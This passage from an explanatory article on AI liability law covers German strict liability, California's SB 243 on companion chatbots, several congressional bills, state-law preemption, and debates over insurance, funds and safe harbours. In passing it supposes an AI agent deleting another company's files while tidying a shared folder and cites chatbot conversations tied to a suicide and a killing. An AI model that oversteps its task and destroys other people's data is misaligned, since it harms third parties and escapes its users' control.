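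If the Santa Monica collision had happened in Germany, Waymo would almost certainly have had to pay the nine-year-old girl whether or not its car was going too fast, so it would have mattered far less what a careful driver would have done. German law also does not hold children under ten responsible for accidents with motor vehicles unless they acted deliberately, so running into the road would not have reduced her award.

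Legislators still see the rule as useful. According to Hausding (2026), in *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*, the Bundestag was due to vote in July 2026 on extending it to electric scooters so that injured people could claim compensation more easily.

As in the United States, a private owner's insurer may not think it worth suing the manufacturer over a software defect. The EU directive could help, because an insurer that takes over an injured person's claim can use the same presumptions and disclosure rules. That should make suing over a defect cheaper, at least for health insurers.

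### California's right to sue over companion chatbots

The United States has no comparable general law on AI products, but states have passed laws on narrower problems. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts customer-service bots and some video-game characters. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, and many people use ChatGPT for company, the law may cover ChatGPT, though OpenAI could argue that it is a general tool.

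An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The plaintiff does not have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product. If an operator failed to remind 10,000 children to take a break, and each could prove an injury from one violation, it would owe at least $10 million. Those injuries would be difficult to prove, since it is hard to say what harm a missing reminder does.

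SB 243 took effect too late for the Raines to use it. Another family whose child has died would still have to prove that the violation caused the death, and the $1,000 minimum would be irrelevant to them. The law leaves other claims intact, but a company that had the required procedure might cite it as evidence of care.

### Bills in Congress that would widen liability

The AI LEAD Act would bring the United States closest to the EU's approach. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Deployers could be liable as developers if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. States could keep stronger protections.

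The bill would end OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, at least for claims under the act. It could not remove the First Amendment defence, because Congress cannot override the Constitution by statute. Neither chamber appears to have passed it.

A newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If an AI agent deleted another company's files while tidying a shared folder, that company might no longer need to prove the developer was careless. The user who lost money when the agent bought too many vitamins would probably get no help from the act, because a customer is not a third party.

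Cases in which a user deliberately hurts somebody are harder. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, was a third party, but OpenAI could argue that the killing was her son's action, not the model's. The final wording will have to specify how much a model must do itself and whether "unintended" refers to the developer's intentions or the user's.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors promoted its safety standards and civil penalties when they released an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties normally go to the government, so the liability provisions matter more to victims.

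Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has also drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any of these proposals that have not passed by then.

### Attempts to limit liability or override state law

Other legislators want to protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer from some suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor, uses its AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its limits, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The doctor would remain liable for malpractice. The bill would not affect Winters' case, because no professional was using ChatGPT.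 It does not appear to have passed, and Florida's SB 1616, another proposal to limit liability, failed.

Congress could instead override state AI laws (preemption). A budget bill included a ten-year freeze on such laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so those laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

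In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the draft's rules for the most advanced models separately as the FRONTIER Act, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes. In September a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

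The politics have moved in the coalition's favour. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that none of the three main federal bills on advanced AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. No general federal override is in force.

If an override of state law did pass, its effect on damages suits would depend on its wording. SB 243 and AB 316, which bars defendants in California from blaming an AI's autonomy, would be obvious targets because they single out AI. Negligence and product liability law apply to everybody, so a clause preserving general laws could leave *Raine* untouched. But an override that covered any state-law duty on AI developers could end most of the suits against OpenAI without giving the families another way to seek damages.

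### Arguments for and against wider liability

Supporters of wider liability mostly argue that it makes companies careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state bill that would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced AI. The institute says this would give developers a "powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". The bill would also ban forced arbitration and void contracts that make other businesses cover a developer's liability. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a second model bill from the institute, would instead classify the models as products and allow joint liability along the supply chain.

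The deterrence argument is sound where victims can identify the harm and afford to sue. It is weaker for small losses, because most people would not spend months pursuing a few hundred dollars as Moffatt did. It is also weak for disasters so large that the developer could never pay for the damage. Compensation is the stronger reason for strict liability, because an injured bystander had no say in the risk and the developer can spread the cost across its customers.

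The main objection is that liability could stop companies from offering useful products. American makers of light aircraft built about 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, and that year Congress barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old. Recession, fuel costs and a large supply of used planes also reduced sales, so it is unclear exactly how much of the decline liability caused. Still, a small AI company could face the same problem if it cannot insure against one very large claim.

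The EU's lawmakers took the opposite view, arguing that clear rules would encourage people to adopt AI. That is plausible for hospitals and other cautious buyers, but a rule can be clear without being strict. A rule that developers never pay, for example, would also reduce uncertainty, but victims would bear the losses.

Compulsory insurance would compensate victims when the company responsible cannot pay. It works for cars because governments register them and insurers have long records of crashes. Chatbots have no such registration or records, and American insurers have started excluding AI from ordinary policies. If no insurer sold the cover, requiring it would amount to a ban. Starting with narrow uses, such as chatbots that give advice about medicines, would make more sense because insurers could measure their error rates.

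A no-fault fund would pay victims without a lawsuit. The EU directive lets member states use such funds when nobody liable can pay, preferably without public money. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. A fund for chatbot harms could handle wrong doses fairly easily, but someone would still have to decide which suicides a chatbot had caused.

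A badly designed levy could also reward carelessness. Suppose two developers like the one in the earlier dosage example each answer 10 million questions a year. One spends $1 million on a safety check and has five injuries, while the other has no check and 20 injuries. At $200,000 per injury, the combined harm is $5 million.

| Cost per question | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
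| Each developer pays for its own injuries | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| Both pay an equal levy into a fund | 35 cents | 25 cents |

Under the equal levy, a careful developer pays more than a careless one. A fund would have to charge each company according to its record, as insurers do with drivers. That would require the kind of injury reports that no American regulator now collects for chatbots.

Safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they follow set safety rules, appeal to developers because the rules make clear in advance what the law requires. They could also give companies a reason to test their models properly. But written rules for AI go out of date quickly, and a company with full immunity has less reason to fix a danger the rules missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for liability for severe harms with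 no blanket safe harbour, partly because the federal framework it reviewed would not let the government's evaluators block a release.

A safe harbour would be easier to defend if it protected companies that followed good safety rules from punitive damages but still required them to compensate the people they injured. The EU directive gives companies less protection. Following mandatory safety rules is a defence only if those rules caused the defect, and breaking one can lead a court to presume a defect.
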